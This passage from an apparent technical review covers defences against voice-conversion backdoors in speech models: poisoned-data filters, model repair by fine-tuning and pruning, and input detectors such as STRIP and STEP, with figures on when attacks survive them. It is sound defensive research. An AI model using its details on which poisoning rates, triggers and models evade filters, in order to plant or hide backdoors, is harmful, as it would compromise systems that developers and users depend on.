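Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech could not distinguish poisoned clips from synthetic clips added for legitimate reasons. Developers use text-to-speech systems to generate extra recordings of rare words. Ye and colleagues list privacy protection among the uses of voice conversion, so a dataset's collector might convert every recording to hide the contributors' identities. The detector would flag every clip in that dataset, and deleting them would leave nothing to train on.

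The developer can instead check which labels the flagged clips have. If a synthetic voice says all ten commands and each clip has the right label, nothing in those clips would train the network to associate that voice with one command. A voice that occurs under only one label deserves a closer look, but it may still be harmless, because a developer who generated extra clips for one rare command, all in the same voice, would have produced the same pattern. Only a record of which clips the developer generated can distinguish this case from poisoning.

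### Two groups inside one class

Other filters use the network to find poisoned clips. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, examines how it represents the clips, removes the suspicious ones and trains a new model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on a difference in how a backdoored network processes poisoned and genuine examples with the same label. The network labels a genuine clip "stop" because of the word, but gives a converted "go" the same label because of the trigger voice. The two clips should therefore produce different activations, the numbers that the network computes internally.

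Their procedure, *activation clustering*, needs no trusted data:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. Run each training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by the class that the network assigns to them, and condense each set of activations to a few numbers.
4. Split every class into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each example in the group with the nearest average.
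5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to decide whether a class is poisoned. The simplest is to compare the groups' sizes. In their experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while more than 99% of poisoned examples ended up in a different group from the genuine ones. The "stop" class in the speech example has about 2,323 clips, of which 213 are converted, so separating them perfectly would give an obvious split of 9% to 91%.

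Another way is the *silhouette score*, which measures how distinct the groups are. For each example, let $a$ be the average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ the average distance to the other group. The score is the average over all examples of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score approaches 1 for compact groups that lie far apart and 0 for groups that overlap. When there is no clean data for comparison, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspicious if its score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

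In the third method, the developer trains a new model without the suspicious group and uses it to classify that group. Let $l$ be the number of examples the new model assigns to their existing label and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. The group counts as poisoned if $l/p$ is below a threshold, by default 1. That default suits attacks that relabel examples from a single class, but it could fail on converted voices. The 213 clips in the example come from all ten commands, about 21 from each. A new model without the backdoor would assign about 21 clips to each word, including "stop", so $l/p$ would be close to 1 even though nine tenths of the labels are wrong. A higher threshold would fix this, because $l/p$ is much larger for a group of genuine clips.

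Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on images and text, not audio. Poisoned clips formed one cluster in the plot by Cai and colleagues, which suggests that the method could work on converted voices. But a class of speech clips might also split for reasons other than poisoning, for example into high and low voices. Chen and colleagues report that their method works on classes with such subgroups, though not on audio.

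The image results also include failures at low poisoning rates and with subtle triggers. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), activation clustering did not find two well-separated groups when 0.4% of the data was poisoned. The smallest attack in the 2022 study by Cai and colleagues poisoned 50 clips, about 0.23% of the data. According to the 2021 overview, data with subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel, doesn't separate well from clean data in feature space. A change of voice affects the whole clip, so it may be easier to separate than one pixel.

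### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example separately instead of splitting the class into groups. If a class contains a small poisoned group whose features differ from the rest, that group stretches the class in one direction. The filter finds the direction in which the features vary most and measures how far each example lies from the class average along it:

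$$s_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

- $R(x_i)$ is the list of features that the trained network computes for example $x_i$.
- $\bar{R}$ is the average of these lists over the class.
- $v$ is the direction of greatest variation, the top singular vector of the centred features.

The developer estimates the largest number of poisoned examples a class might plausibly contain, removes one and a half times that many examples, starting with the highest scores, and retrains from scratch. In a standard image dataset with 5,000 images per class, Tran and colleagues used 250 poisoned images to plant a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images, and the retrained network misclassified triggered images at a rate within 1% of a clean network's.

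The filter removes examples from every class because the developer doesn't know which one is the target. If the developer expects at most 213 poisoned clips, the filter removes about 320 clips from each of ten commands, or 15% of the dataset. Even if it finds every poisoned clip, it also removes nearly 3,000 clean ones.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the scores separate the two groups almost perfectly. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of the clean and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that

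$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

For the proof to guarantee that the filter works, the averages must be about 8 standard deviations apart with 213 converted clips in the "stop" class, and about 16 apart with 50. The filter may also work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why small attacks are harder to find.

Huang and colleagues applied this filter to partly converted voices. They scored 50 clean and 50 poisoned clips on two command models and found that the poisoned clips often scored only slightly higher than the clean ones. They present this as evidence that their attack resists the filter.

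That result may be due to the equal numbers of clean and poisoned clips. The average of a class lies between the averages of its clean and poisoned clips, closer to that of the larger group. If the poisoned share is $\varepsilon$, the poisoned group's average is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as far from the class average as the clean group's. Ignoring variation within each group, the ratio of their scores is the square of this. At 9% poisoned, the ratio is about 100. At 50% it is 1, so the scores can't separate the groups, however different the voices are. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated the average and the direction from these 100 clips or from the full training set. If they used the 100 clips, the test was bound to fail. The test also used models trained with the attacker's modified procedure, so it is weak evidence about the basic attack.

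Spectral signatures have failed on images when the poisoned images were correctly labelled and when a dataset contained several backdoors. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter against an attack that doesn't mislabel its images. The filter flagged 135 images per test, enough to cover all 100 poisoned ones, but in most tests it found none of them. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), all the defences, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, sometimes failed when several attacks had poisoned the same dataset. This is a reason to doubt that either filter would reliably catch several trigger voices at once.

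### Clustering speech without its labels

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of data filters on spoken commands in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*. Their own filter learns a representation of speech without using the labels, so false labels can't distort it. They train a network called DINO on the poisoned recordings. They give two copies of the network the same clip with different noise and reverberation added, and adjust one copy to match the other's output. K-means then sorts the clips into 1,000 clusters. In each cluster, the filter keeps the clips with the most common label and discards the rest.

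In the main experiment, a quiet clap was added to 5,407 clips from a class of miscellaneous words, and the clips were labelled "left". The training set had 85,511 clips in twelve classes, and the attacked model was a ResNet50. An optional second stage of the defence uses the filtered data to find features that separate the labels better, then repeats the clustering.

| Filter | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
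|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Random removal | 29.78% | 30.04% | 99.51% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 24.39% | 99.26% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | 99.51% |
| DINO, one stage | 99.57% | 7.42% | 1.72% |
| DINO, two stages | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% |

The two older filters did badly, but the test was unfavourable to them. The dataset had only 3,577 genuine recordings of "left", so about 60% of the clips with that label were poisoned. Both filters assume that poison is the minority in its class. When it isn't, a rule that removes the smaller group removes the genuine clips. Thebaud and colleagues acknowledge that these filters have worked with smaller shares of poison. The share is 9% in the converted-voice example, so this test doesn't show that the filters would fail in that case.

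The DINO filter also worked when the trigger was a whistle, leaving an attack success rate of 1.23%. It worked less well on a bark (22.06%) and on music that lasted the whole clip (20.83%). It failed when the clap was at 50% of its original volume instead of 10%, removing only 0.02% of the poisoned clips and leaving an attack success rate of 99.51%.

This is probably because the loud clap dominated the representation. A clip with a quiet clap lies near clips with similar speech, where its false label is in the minority. Clips with a loud clap lie near each other, and all are labeled "left", so that label is in the majority and the filter keeps them.

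Converted voices could cause the same failure. Conversion changes the whole recording, and researchers originally adapted DINO to speech to represent speakers. If DINO groups clips by voice, the converted clips will form their own clusters, all labelled "stop", and the filter will keep them. If it groups them by word, a converted "go" will land among genuine recordings of "go", and the filter will discard it. Thebaud and colleagues did not test converted speech, so it is unclear which would happen. A representation that suppresses the speaker, such as those voice converters extract from source recordings, would be safer against this attack. It would not help against clean-label poisoning, since the filter detects only labels that disagree with their neighbours.

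Thebaud and colleagues also tried removing clips only from the class with the most flagged clips. This reduced the loss of clean data in the main experiment from 5.50% to 0.26%. But when they poisoned a tenth of the "no" recordings (about 313 clips), the filter picked the wrong class and left all the poison in the data, and the attack succeeded 97.53% of the time. The converted-voice attack typically uses about that many clips or fewer, so this shortcut would be risky against it.

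### How much poison a filter leaves behind

An attack can still succeed despite a high detection rate if enough poisoned clips remain. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned clips and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In the dataset of about 21,300 clips, it would remove 192 of the 213 poisoned clips and about 1,055 clean ones, leaving 21 poisoned clips.

The 21 clips the filter leaves are less than half the smallest number reported to work, which is around 50 for both timbre and emotional conversion. Nobody has reported a test with so few clips, so 21 could still be harmful. If the attacker had poisoned 500 clips, the same filter would leave 50, which was enough for Cai and colleagues' attack on an LSTM.

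The experiments with claps suggest that even fewer poisoned clips can be dangerous. In the main test by Thebaud and colleagues, about 15 poisoned clips remained after the two-stage filter, and the attack almost never worked. When they changed the target label from "left" to "on", about 11 remained, but the attack success rate was 7.60%, or 36.03% with the shortcut of filtering only one class. The outcome evidently depends on more than the number of poisoned clips that remain.

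How much a filter weakens the backdoor also depends on which poisoned clips it misses. A word check with a recogniser that is right 95% of the time would perform about as well as the filter in this example, but nearly all of the 21 clips it leaves would be correctly labelled recordings of "stop", which contribute much less to the backdoor than relabelled clips do. A filter that misses clips at random would leave about 19 with false labels.

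The loss of clean clips is tolerable. When Thebaud and colleagues ran their filter on an unpoisoned dataset, it removed 5.45% of the clips and reduced accuracy from 94.56% to 93.76%. However, a word check will most often flag recordings that are hard to recognise, such as those of people with unusual accents, and a model trained without them will probably work less well for those speakers.

Developers can avoid most of this loss by reviewing the flagged clips instead of deleting them. The 1,247 flagged clips in the example last about 21 minutes in total, and one in six or seven is poisoned. A reviewer can check each clip against its label and return the genuine ones to the dataset.

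### Records of where clips came from

Records of where a dataset came from can expose inaudible tampering. Chen and colleagues list malicious curators, crowd workers and compromised data sources as possible attackers, and each requires different records.

A list of cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the contents of each file, is the best record for detecting changes made to a dataset after its publication. Replacing a recording with a converted version changes its hash, so comparing the files with the original list would identify all 213 poisoned files without any false alarms. This would also catch the insider imagined by Ye and colleagues, provided that the customer keeps the list and someone other than the insider checks the files just before training. Hashes don't help if the publisher poisoned the data before computing them, as in the scenario Cai and colleagues describe.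 The developer would then need an earlier copy or the contributors' original recordings.

If a crowdsourced dataset records who submitted each clip, then once a filter or reviewer finds one poisoned clip, the developer can check everything else from the same account. Contributor records also make voice checks more precise. File names in the Speech Commands dataset begin with an anonymous code for the speaker, so recordings with the same code should have the same voice. If an attacker converts a clip and leaves its file name unchanged, its voice will no longer match that speaker's other recordings, even if the label is correct.

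## Removing the backdoor from a trained model

A developer who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, and one who discovers the poisoning late may not want to retrain from scratch. Both can try to repair the model instead. The two standard methods are *fine-tuning*, which trains the model further on clean data, and *pruning*, which deletes units of the network that are inactive on clean data. On converted-voice backdoors, plain fine-tuning has left much of the backdoor in place, and pruning has reduced accuracy too much. A modified form of fine-tuning has done better, though on only two networks.

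### Why clean data might not erase the rule

A network that trains on new data tends to lose some of what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning on clean clips relies on this effect to remove the backdoor. But clean clips don't contain the trigger, so none of them contradicts the link the network learned between the trigger and the attacker's label.

Let $\mathcal{L}_c$ be the loss on clean clips and $\mathcal{L}_b$ the loss on triggered clips that carry the target label, which is low as long as the backdoor works. One small step of fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ changes the second loss by approximately

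$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_b \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_c$$

The backdoor weakens only if this change is positive, which requires the two gradients to point in partly opposite directions. In a model that has learned both the clean data and the backdoor well, both gradients are close to zero, so the first steps do very little. Any forgetting of the backdoor is a side effect of fitting the clean data. More steps, a higher learning rate or unfamiliar data should all make forgetting more likely.

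### What fine-tuning has achieved

The table compares attack success rates before and after fine-tuning. The first three rows cover converted-voice attacks on classifiers. The last two cover attacks on models that output text, with a person's natural voice as the trigger.

| Study | Model and task | Clean data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | VGG19, commands | Amount not stated | About 99% | About half as high |
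| Ye and colleagues | RawNet3, speakers | Amount not stated | Almost 100% | Little changed after 20 epochs |
| Cai and colleagues | ResNet-18, commands | 10% of the clean training clips | About 98% | Above 45% |
| *You Are the Trigger* | Whisper-medium, transcription | Three separate datasets | 55.4% and 66.4% | 0% to 2.3% |
| *You Are the Trigger* | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, transcription | The same three datasets | 41.8% and 50.9% | 0% to 45.7% |

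The two results on command models agree fairly well. Fine-tuning roughly halved the attack's success rate, so an attacker would still get the chosen label almost half the time. Huang and colleagues also report that success fell as fine-tuning continued, but that their partial timbre conversion attack largely survived on two command models trained with their modified procedure.

In *You Are the Trigger*, the researchers took models with backdoors triggered by the voices of Dev Patel and Naomi Watts and fine-tuned them on three clean datasets. On Whisper-medium, fine-tuning on any one of the datasets practically removed the backdoor, even when the dataset contained no speech by the person whose voice was the trigger. The paper calls this the attack's most important limitation and concludes that the threat applies only to models that people use without further fine-tuning.

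The backdoors in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B often survived fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speech, the model still produced the false transcript for 19.2% of clips of Patel and 45.7% of clips of Watts, the two trigger voices. Fine-tuning on other people's recordings from VoxCeleb, the collection that supplied the trigger voices, reduced the rate to 2.8% for Patel but only to 30.2% for Watts. Both rates fell to 0% only when the fine-tuning data included Patel's and Watts's own speech without the false transcript. Those recordings contradict the hidden rule, but a defender who doesn't know whose voice is the trigger wouldn't know to include them.

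If the trigger is a converted voice, fine-tuning on real recordings of the trigger speaker might not weaken the backdoor, because such recordings never set it off in RawNet3. The defender would probably need to fine-tune on converted clips with correct labels.

### What could explain the difference

Ye and colleagues attribute their two results to the task each model performs. They argue that the false identity merges more effectively with a speaker model's representation of the target speaker, and that the link survives further training on clean data. This is plausible, because a speaker model still needs the voice features that the backdoor uses when it trains on clean data, whereas a keyword model doesn't need them to recognize clean commands.

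Nobody has tested this explanation by training one architecture on both tasks and fine-tuning it in the same way. VGG19 and RawNet3 also differ in their inputs, datasets and training settings. The task can't explain every difference, because Whisper and Qwen both transcribed speech, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the same data with the same two trigger voices. Qwen didn't start with a stronger backdoor either, since its success rates before fine-tuning were lower than Whisper's. The type of model probably matters, although the attackers also prepared the two models for the backdoor in slightly different ways.

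The best evidence on how much data is needed to remove a backdoor comes from an attack triggered by a siren. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) planted a backdoor in HuBERT, a general speech model that developers adapt to their own tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning for transcription on 10 hours of labelled speech, the model got 11.4% of words wrong in clean recordings and 98.4% when a siren sounded. The researchers then increased training from 25,000 to 80,000 updates and tried between 10 and 100 hours of speech. With 80 hours or more, the error rate with the siren fell below 20%.

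Yun and colleagues kept the number of updates at 80,000 while they varied the amount of data, so the improvement with more hours doesn't come merely from longer training. However, the repair took almost 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 80 hours of speech, more than 13 times the length of the ten-command training set in the earlier example. Using 200 hours of speech instead of 100 to plant the backdoor let the attacker regain some of its effect when the defender had 60 hours or less, but not when the defender had more.

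No comparable experiment exists for converted voices. Cai and colleagues tested only one amount of clean data, about 2,000 clips, and one learning rate, 0.005, half the rate they had used to train ResNet-18 originally. Ye and colleagues don't report how much data or what learning rate they used. A higher learning rate or more clips might have removed these backdoors, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, so the results don't establish how effective fine-tuning can be.

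### Pruning

Pruning starts from the assumption that a backdoor has its own units, which stay dormant until the trigger appears. The defender runs clean clips through the network, records each unit's average activation, and deletes the least active units first. *Fine-pruning* adds a round of fine-tuning to recover lost accuracy.

When Cai and colleagues pruned their backdoored ResNet-18, the attack success rate fell substantially only after they had deleted many units, and benign accuracy fell by almost the same amount. They explain that a converted voice is a global and complex trigger, so the units that respond to it also process ordinary speech, and deleting them damages speech recognition.

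In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) examined individual units in networks backdoored with audio triggers other than converted voices. They deleted one unit at a time and measured how much the loss rose on clean clips and on triggered clips with the target label. If both losses rise, the unit contributes to both normal classification and the backdoor, and they call it a *hybrid* neuron. They found hybrid neurons in a network whose trigger was a fixed block in the spectrogram, so these neurons are not limited to triggers that change the whole clip, such as converted voices.

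Pruning also works badly against short, simple triggers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, fine-pruning reduced the success of an ultrasonic pulse on a ResNet from 100% to 7.81%, but accuracy fell from 93.68% to 28.71%. On an LSTM, accuracy fell to 51.42% and the pulse still worked 97.21% of the time. Yun and colleagues found the same trade-off with their siren. Pruning 60% of HuBERT reduced the error rate with the siren from 98.4% to 37.3%, but raised it on clean speech from 11.4% to 23.4%.

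The most encouraging results come from Schoof and colleagues, who pruned speaker models whose backdoors were triggered by real emotional speech. Pruning only the last convolutional layer, the usual choice, hardly weakened some of the attacks, so they also pruned earlier layers. Deleting a small share of units in many layers worked best. With surprised speech as the trigger, this reduced the attack success rate by around 40% and left accuracy almost intact. The success rate before pruning was roughly 80% to 95%, so the attack would still have worked about half the time.

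Neutral speech was a harder trigger to remove. Schoof and colleagues suggest that it strongly activates units that clean speech also uses, much as Cai's group argue for converted voices. Schoof's group did not fine-tune after pruning, which might have let them remove more units without losing accuracy. Nobody has tried light pruning across many layers on a converted-voice backdoor.

Two other studies report that their attacks survived pruning. Huang and colleagues found that partial timbre conversion survived it on two command models. *EventTrojan* (2023) attacked models that rate speech quality, using voice conversion as one of its triggers. Its attack success stayed above 93% after pruning at a rate of 20%. Fine-tuning had a large effect on only one of its two datasets, where success fell to about 55%. Speech-quality models output a score instead of a class, so these figures are not directly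 comparable with those for classifiers.

### Fine-tuning with a penalty on large gradients

Zhou and colleagues also propose a repair method that changes what fine-tuning optimises. They found that backdoor and hybrid neurons usually have larger gradients on clean clips than neurons that serve only the clean task. Clean data therefore do affect the backdoor's units. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, adjusts those units only to classify clean clips better, which doesn't require removing the backdoor. The new method adds a penalty on the size of the gradient:

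$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(\theta) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(\theta) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on clean clips, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this loss exactly would require second derivatives for every pair of parameters, so the method uses an approximation:

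1. Compute the ordinary gradient $g_1$ at the current parameters.
2. Take a short trial step in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and compute a second gradient $g_2$ there.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them with the mixture $(1-\alpha)g_1 + \alpha g_2$, where $\alpha$ is 0.7.

In the experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had 5% of the clean data, or roughly 1,000 clips. The table gives the results for the converted-voice attack on two command models.

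| Network | Measure | No repair | Fine-pruning | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWT | Attack success rate | 99.83% | 23.18% | 15.90% |
| KWT | Benign accuracy | 91.16% | 71.60% | 84.11% |
| EAT | Attack success rate | 99.08% | 0.00% | 2.79% |
| EAT | Benign accuracy | 95.36% | 9.97% | 95.33% |

On EAT, the gradient penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor with no measurable loss of accuracy. Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but it also left the model with 9.97% accuracy on ten commands, which is no better than guessing. The repair of KWT was less complete. Accuracy fell seven points to 84%, and the attack still succeeded 15.90% of the time. A model with 84% accuracy would give the target label to fewer than 2% of clips if it spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels, so the higher rate suggests that part of the backdoor remains.

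Zhou and colleagues did not try plain fine-tuning on the converted-voice models, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed there. With other triggers on a ResNet, plain fine-tuning left the fixed spectrogram block working 99.38% of the time and the guitar effect 72.19%, while adding the penalty reduced these rates to 2.92% and 15.99%. However, the method did not weaken FlowMur, an attack that uses a trained model to generate its triggers, on a ResNet trained on 30 commands. The attack's success rate stayed at about 42%.

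More clean data mainly helped preserve accuracy. With the spectrogram block as the trigger, accuracy after repair was 85.20% with 2% of the clean data, 91.06% with 5% and 95.17% with 20%.

### What the defender needs

All three methods require access to the model's weights. A customer who can only send recordings to someone else's model can't prune it, and can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service. Pruning also requires reading the activations of individual units, and the gradient penalty requires control over the training procedure.

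The defender also needs clean data from a trustworthy source. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on a random tenth of the 21,300 clips in the earlier example, 1% of which are poisoned. About 21 of those 2,130 clips would be in the trigger voice with the target label, so fine-tuning would continue to teach the backdoor. With enough trusted data, however, the developer could avoid the problem by training a new model. Yun and colleagues similarly note that the large amounts of labelled speech their successful repair required may remove the reason for using a pretrained model.

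Checking whether the repair worked is harder. Benign accuracy was normal before the repair, so normal accuracy afterwards does not show that the backdoor is gone. The researchers could measure what remained of each backdoor because they had planted it and knew the trigger.

A developer who has found some of the poisoned clips in the training data can use them in a similar way. For a command model, the developer could correct the labels of half the clips, include them in fine-tuning, and keep the other half for testing. Fine-tuning would then train the model directly against the backdoor, as it did when the data for Qwen included the trigger speakers' own speech. If none of 100 held-out clips produced the target label, the rule of three would put the backdoor's remaining success rate below about 3%. Nobody has tested this procedure on a converted-voice backdoor.

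Someone who has only a downloaded model would have to guess the trigger. They could convert clean commands into many voices and look for a voice that always produces the same label. But the backdoors that Ye and colleagues planted in RawNet3 rarely responded to other converted voices, so a search that doesn't include the right voice, or perhaps uses a different converter, could miss a working backdoor.

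## Detecting triggered speech when the model is in use

To use a backdoor, an attacker has to submit a clip that contains the trigger, so a defender can check incoming clips for the trigger without guessing its voice in advance. Several detectors send altered copies of each clip to the model and compare the outputs. Customers can use these detectors even if they can't inspect the model's weights. The detectors work well against added sounds, but the main studies have not tested them on converted voices.

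### Mixing the clip with other speech

STRIP, which researchers first developed for images, mixes several copies of the incoming clip with different clean recordings and runs the mixtures through the model. If someone says "go" and the defender mixes in "left" or "yes", the model becomes unsure which word it is hearing. But if the clip contains a trigger that survives the mixing, the model keeps giving the target label with confidence. STRIP measures the model's uncertainty as the average entropy of its answers:

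$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of mixtures and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for mixture $n$. With ten commands, the entropy is 3.3 if all are equally likely, 1 if the model splits the probability evenly between two words, and about 0.11 if it gives one word 99% and spreads the rest evenly. The defender measures the entropy of known clean clips, chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, and flags any clip whose entropy falls below the threshold that gives that rate.

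Mixing in another recording works well for finding a trigger such as a tone, because the tone stays at its own frequency, where the network can still detect it. A converted voice covers the same frequency range as the added speech, so mixing is likely to obscure the trigger about as much as it obscures the word.

Schoof and colleagues give a similar explanation for STRIP's failure on their emotional triggers. They tested an audio version of it on two speaker models, with sad and neutral speech as triggers. Even when they accepted an error rate of 25% or 50% on one kind of clip, the error rate on the other kind stayed high. The paper swaps the definitions of the two error rates when it interprets them, but the detector would be impractical either way. Sad speech was slightly easier to detect than neutral speech, perhaps because it still stands out when mixed with other emotions. A very distinctive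 trigger voice might also be easier to detect than an ordinary one.

*SpeechGuard*, a 2024 conference paper that appeared as a preprint in July 2026, adapts STRIP to sound. The original method ignores how loud the input is, so the added recording may drown out a quiet clip or barely disturb a loud one. The new version scales the added recording $p$ to the loudness of the input $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha p, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x(t)^2}{10^{q/10}\sum_t p(t)^2}}$$

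where $q$ is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The experiments used $q = 10$, which gives the input ten times the energy of the added recording.

The tests covered two small networks and two datasets of single spoken words, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The triggers were random noise, environmental noise such as a whistle, and a 6-kilohertz pulse that the paper calls ultrasonic, although it is well within human hearing. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of clean clips, the detector missed at most 0.75% of triggered clips on a convolutional network and between 2.55% and 10% on an LSTM. When it was set to wrongly flag only 1%, the detector missed up to 16.1% on the LSTM. The paper explicitly assumes that the attacker adds the same trigger to every clip, which is not true of voice conversion.

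### Looking for fragile triggers too

Wang and colleagues designed their detector, STEP, for a wider range of triggers. They observe that some triggers survive heavy interference, while others stop working after a small change in the acoustics. The backdoor in an earlier attack, for example, responded to the echo of a particular room and failed when the room changed. By contrast, the label of clean speech normally changes when another voice is mixed in but stays the same after a little noise or echo is added. STEP checks for both anomalies using only the model's predicted label, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities.

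1. **Mix.** STEP combines the clip with random clean recordings, $\tilde{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)x_{\text{rand}}$. It uses three values of $\alpha$ and five recordings for each, which makes 15 mixtures.
2. **Distort.** It makes 11 altered versions of the clip that keep the words and the speaker recognisable. The alterations include noise, added or reduced echo, resampling, removal of high frequencies, and a change of speed.
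3. **Record the label changes.** For each value of $\alpha$, it calculates the share of the five mixtures that received a different label from the original clip. For each distortion, it records only whether the label changed.
4. **Compare with clean clips.** Two anomaly detectors, which have learned only from clean clips, score how unusual the results are. One scores the three shares from the mixtures and the other scores the 11 yes-or-no results from the distortions.
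5. **Fuse the scores.** STEP combines the mixing score $s_B$ and the distortion score $s_P$, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and flags the clip if the result exceeds a threshold.

The fused score is

$$s = (1-\beta)\,s_P + \beta\, s_B, \qquad \beta = \frac{1/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_P^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$ are the variances of the two scores on clean clips. The steadier score gets more weight. If the variances were 0.01 for mixing and 0.04 for distortion, $\beta$ would be 0.8. Setting up the detector therefore requires clean recordings but no examples of an attack.

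Each clip needs 26 queries (15 mixtures and 11 distortions) on top of the one that classifies it. The model can process them as a batch, which limits the delay, but a customer who pays per query would pay 27 times as much.

### How well STEP separates clean and triggered clips

Wang and colleagues report two measures, AUROC and the equal error rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered clip scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect ranking gives 100%, guessing gives 50%, and a detector that tends to score clean clips higher gets less than 50%. The equal error rate, also used for synthetic-speech detectors, is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate.

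The main experiment used a speaker recognition model trained on LibriSpeech.

| Trigger | STRIP: AUROC | STEP: AUROC | STEP: equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Environmental sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Raised pitch with a high-pitched signal | 91.61% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Guitar effect | 88.42% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
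| Changed emotion (EmoBack) | 76.56% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Room echo | 76.23% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

STRIP was already nearly perfect on added sounds, so STEP's advantage comes from triggers that change the whole recording. Most of that advantage is due to the distortions. On the emotional trigger, the distortion score alone had an AUROC of 94.37%, while the mixing score alone had 56.61%, barely better than guessing. On the steady tone, the mixing score did better, at 99.84% against 89.52%.

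STRIP also relies on mixing, but it did 20 points better on emotion than STEP's mixing score. This is probably because STRIP uses the model's probabilities, which can show uncertainty growing before the label changes.

STEP worked about as well on a different speaker network, ECAPA-TDNN, and on a command model with the original architecture. It was weaker on two other command models, a convolutional network (average AUROC 92.6%, equal error rate 10.6%) and a recurrent network (average AUROC 91.5%, equal error rate 11.7%).

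At those error rates, STEP would raise too many false alarms for daily use. If the convolutional model received 10,000 commands, ten of which contained the trigger, STEP would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 1,060 ordinary commands. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks, and AUROC and the equal error rate don't show how many more.

Wang and colleagues also played triggered clips through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. STEP flagged every recording that set off the backdoor. But all 180 recordings contained a trigger, so the test doesn't show how often STEP would flag clean speech recorded the same way.

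### Why three other detectors failed

Three more detectors designed for images did badly in the same experiment.

SCALE-UP multiplies the input by a constant and flags it if the prediction stays unusually stable. For a sound clip, this only changes the volume. Many audio models begin by dividing each clip by some measure of its loudness, $r(x)$. Since doubling every sample also doubles the loudness, the change cancels out:

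$$\frac{c\,x}{r(c\,x)} = \frac{c\,x}{c\,r(x)} = \frac{x}{r(x)}$$

SCALE-UP amplifies a clip and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. If the model normalises loudness, it receives exactly the same input each time, so clean and triggered clips look equally stable. SCALE-UP's average AUROC was 50.01%. On a speaker verification system that doesn't normalise loudness, its AUROC exceeded 98% with a tone as the trigger, which supports this explanation.

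NEO replaces short segments of the clip with noise and checks whether the prediction changes. Its average AUROC was 49.56%, no better than chance. Wang and colleagues explain that masking a tenth of a second can't remove a trigger that affects the whole recording. A converted voice would defeat NEO for the same reason. But NEO also did no better than chance on the added sounds, and this explanation applies to them only if they were long. The masks may have missed shorter sounds, because NEO masked only ten random segments and the recordings in that part of LibriSpeech average more than 12 seconds.

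TeCo applies a series of corruptions to each clip and, as Wang and colleagues describe it, flags clips whose label is suspiciously stable. Its average AUROC was 22.82%, so it usually ranked clean clips as more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang and colleagues say that the corruptions damaged clean speech more than the triggers, but that would make triggered clips more stable, and TeCo would have ranked them correctly. If their description of TeCo is right, the low score suggests that the triggers were more fragile than the clean speech. Reversing the ranking would not be reliable, because TeCo ranked ultrasonic clips correctly, with an AUROC of 85.36%.

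### Would STEP detect a converted voice?

None of the seven triggers is a converted voice, but the emotional trigger is the closest because it also changes the character of the speech throughout the clip. Mixing would probably reveal little about a converted voice either, so detection would depend on whether the distortions deactivate the backdoor.

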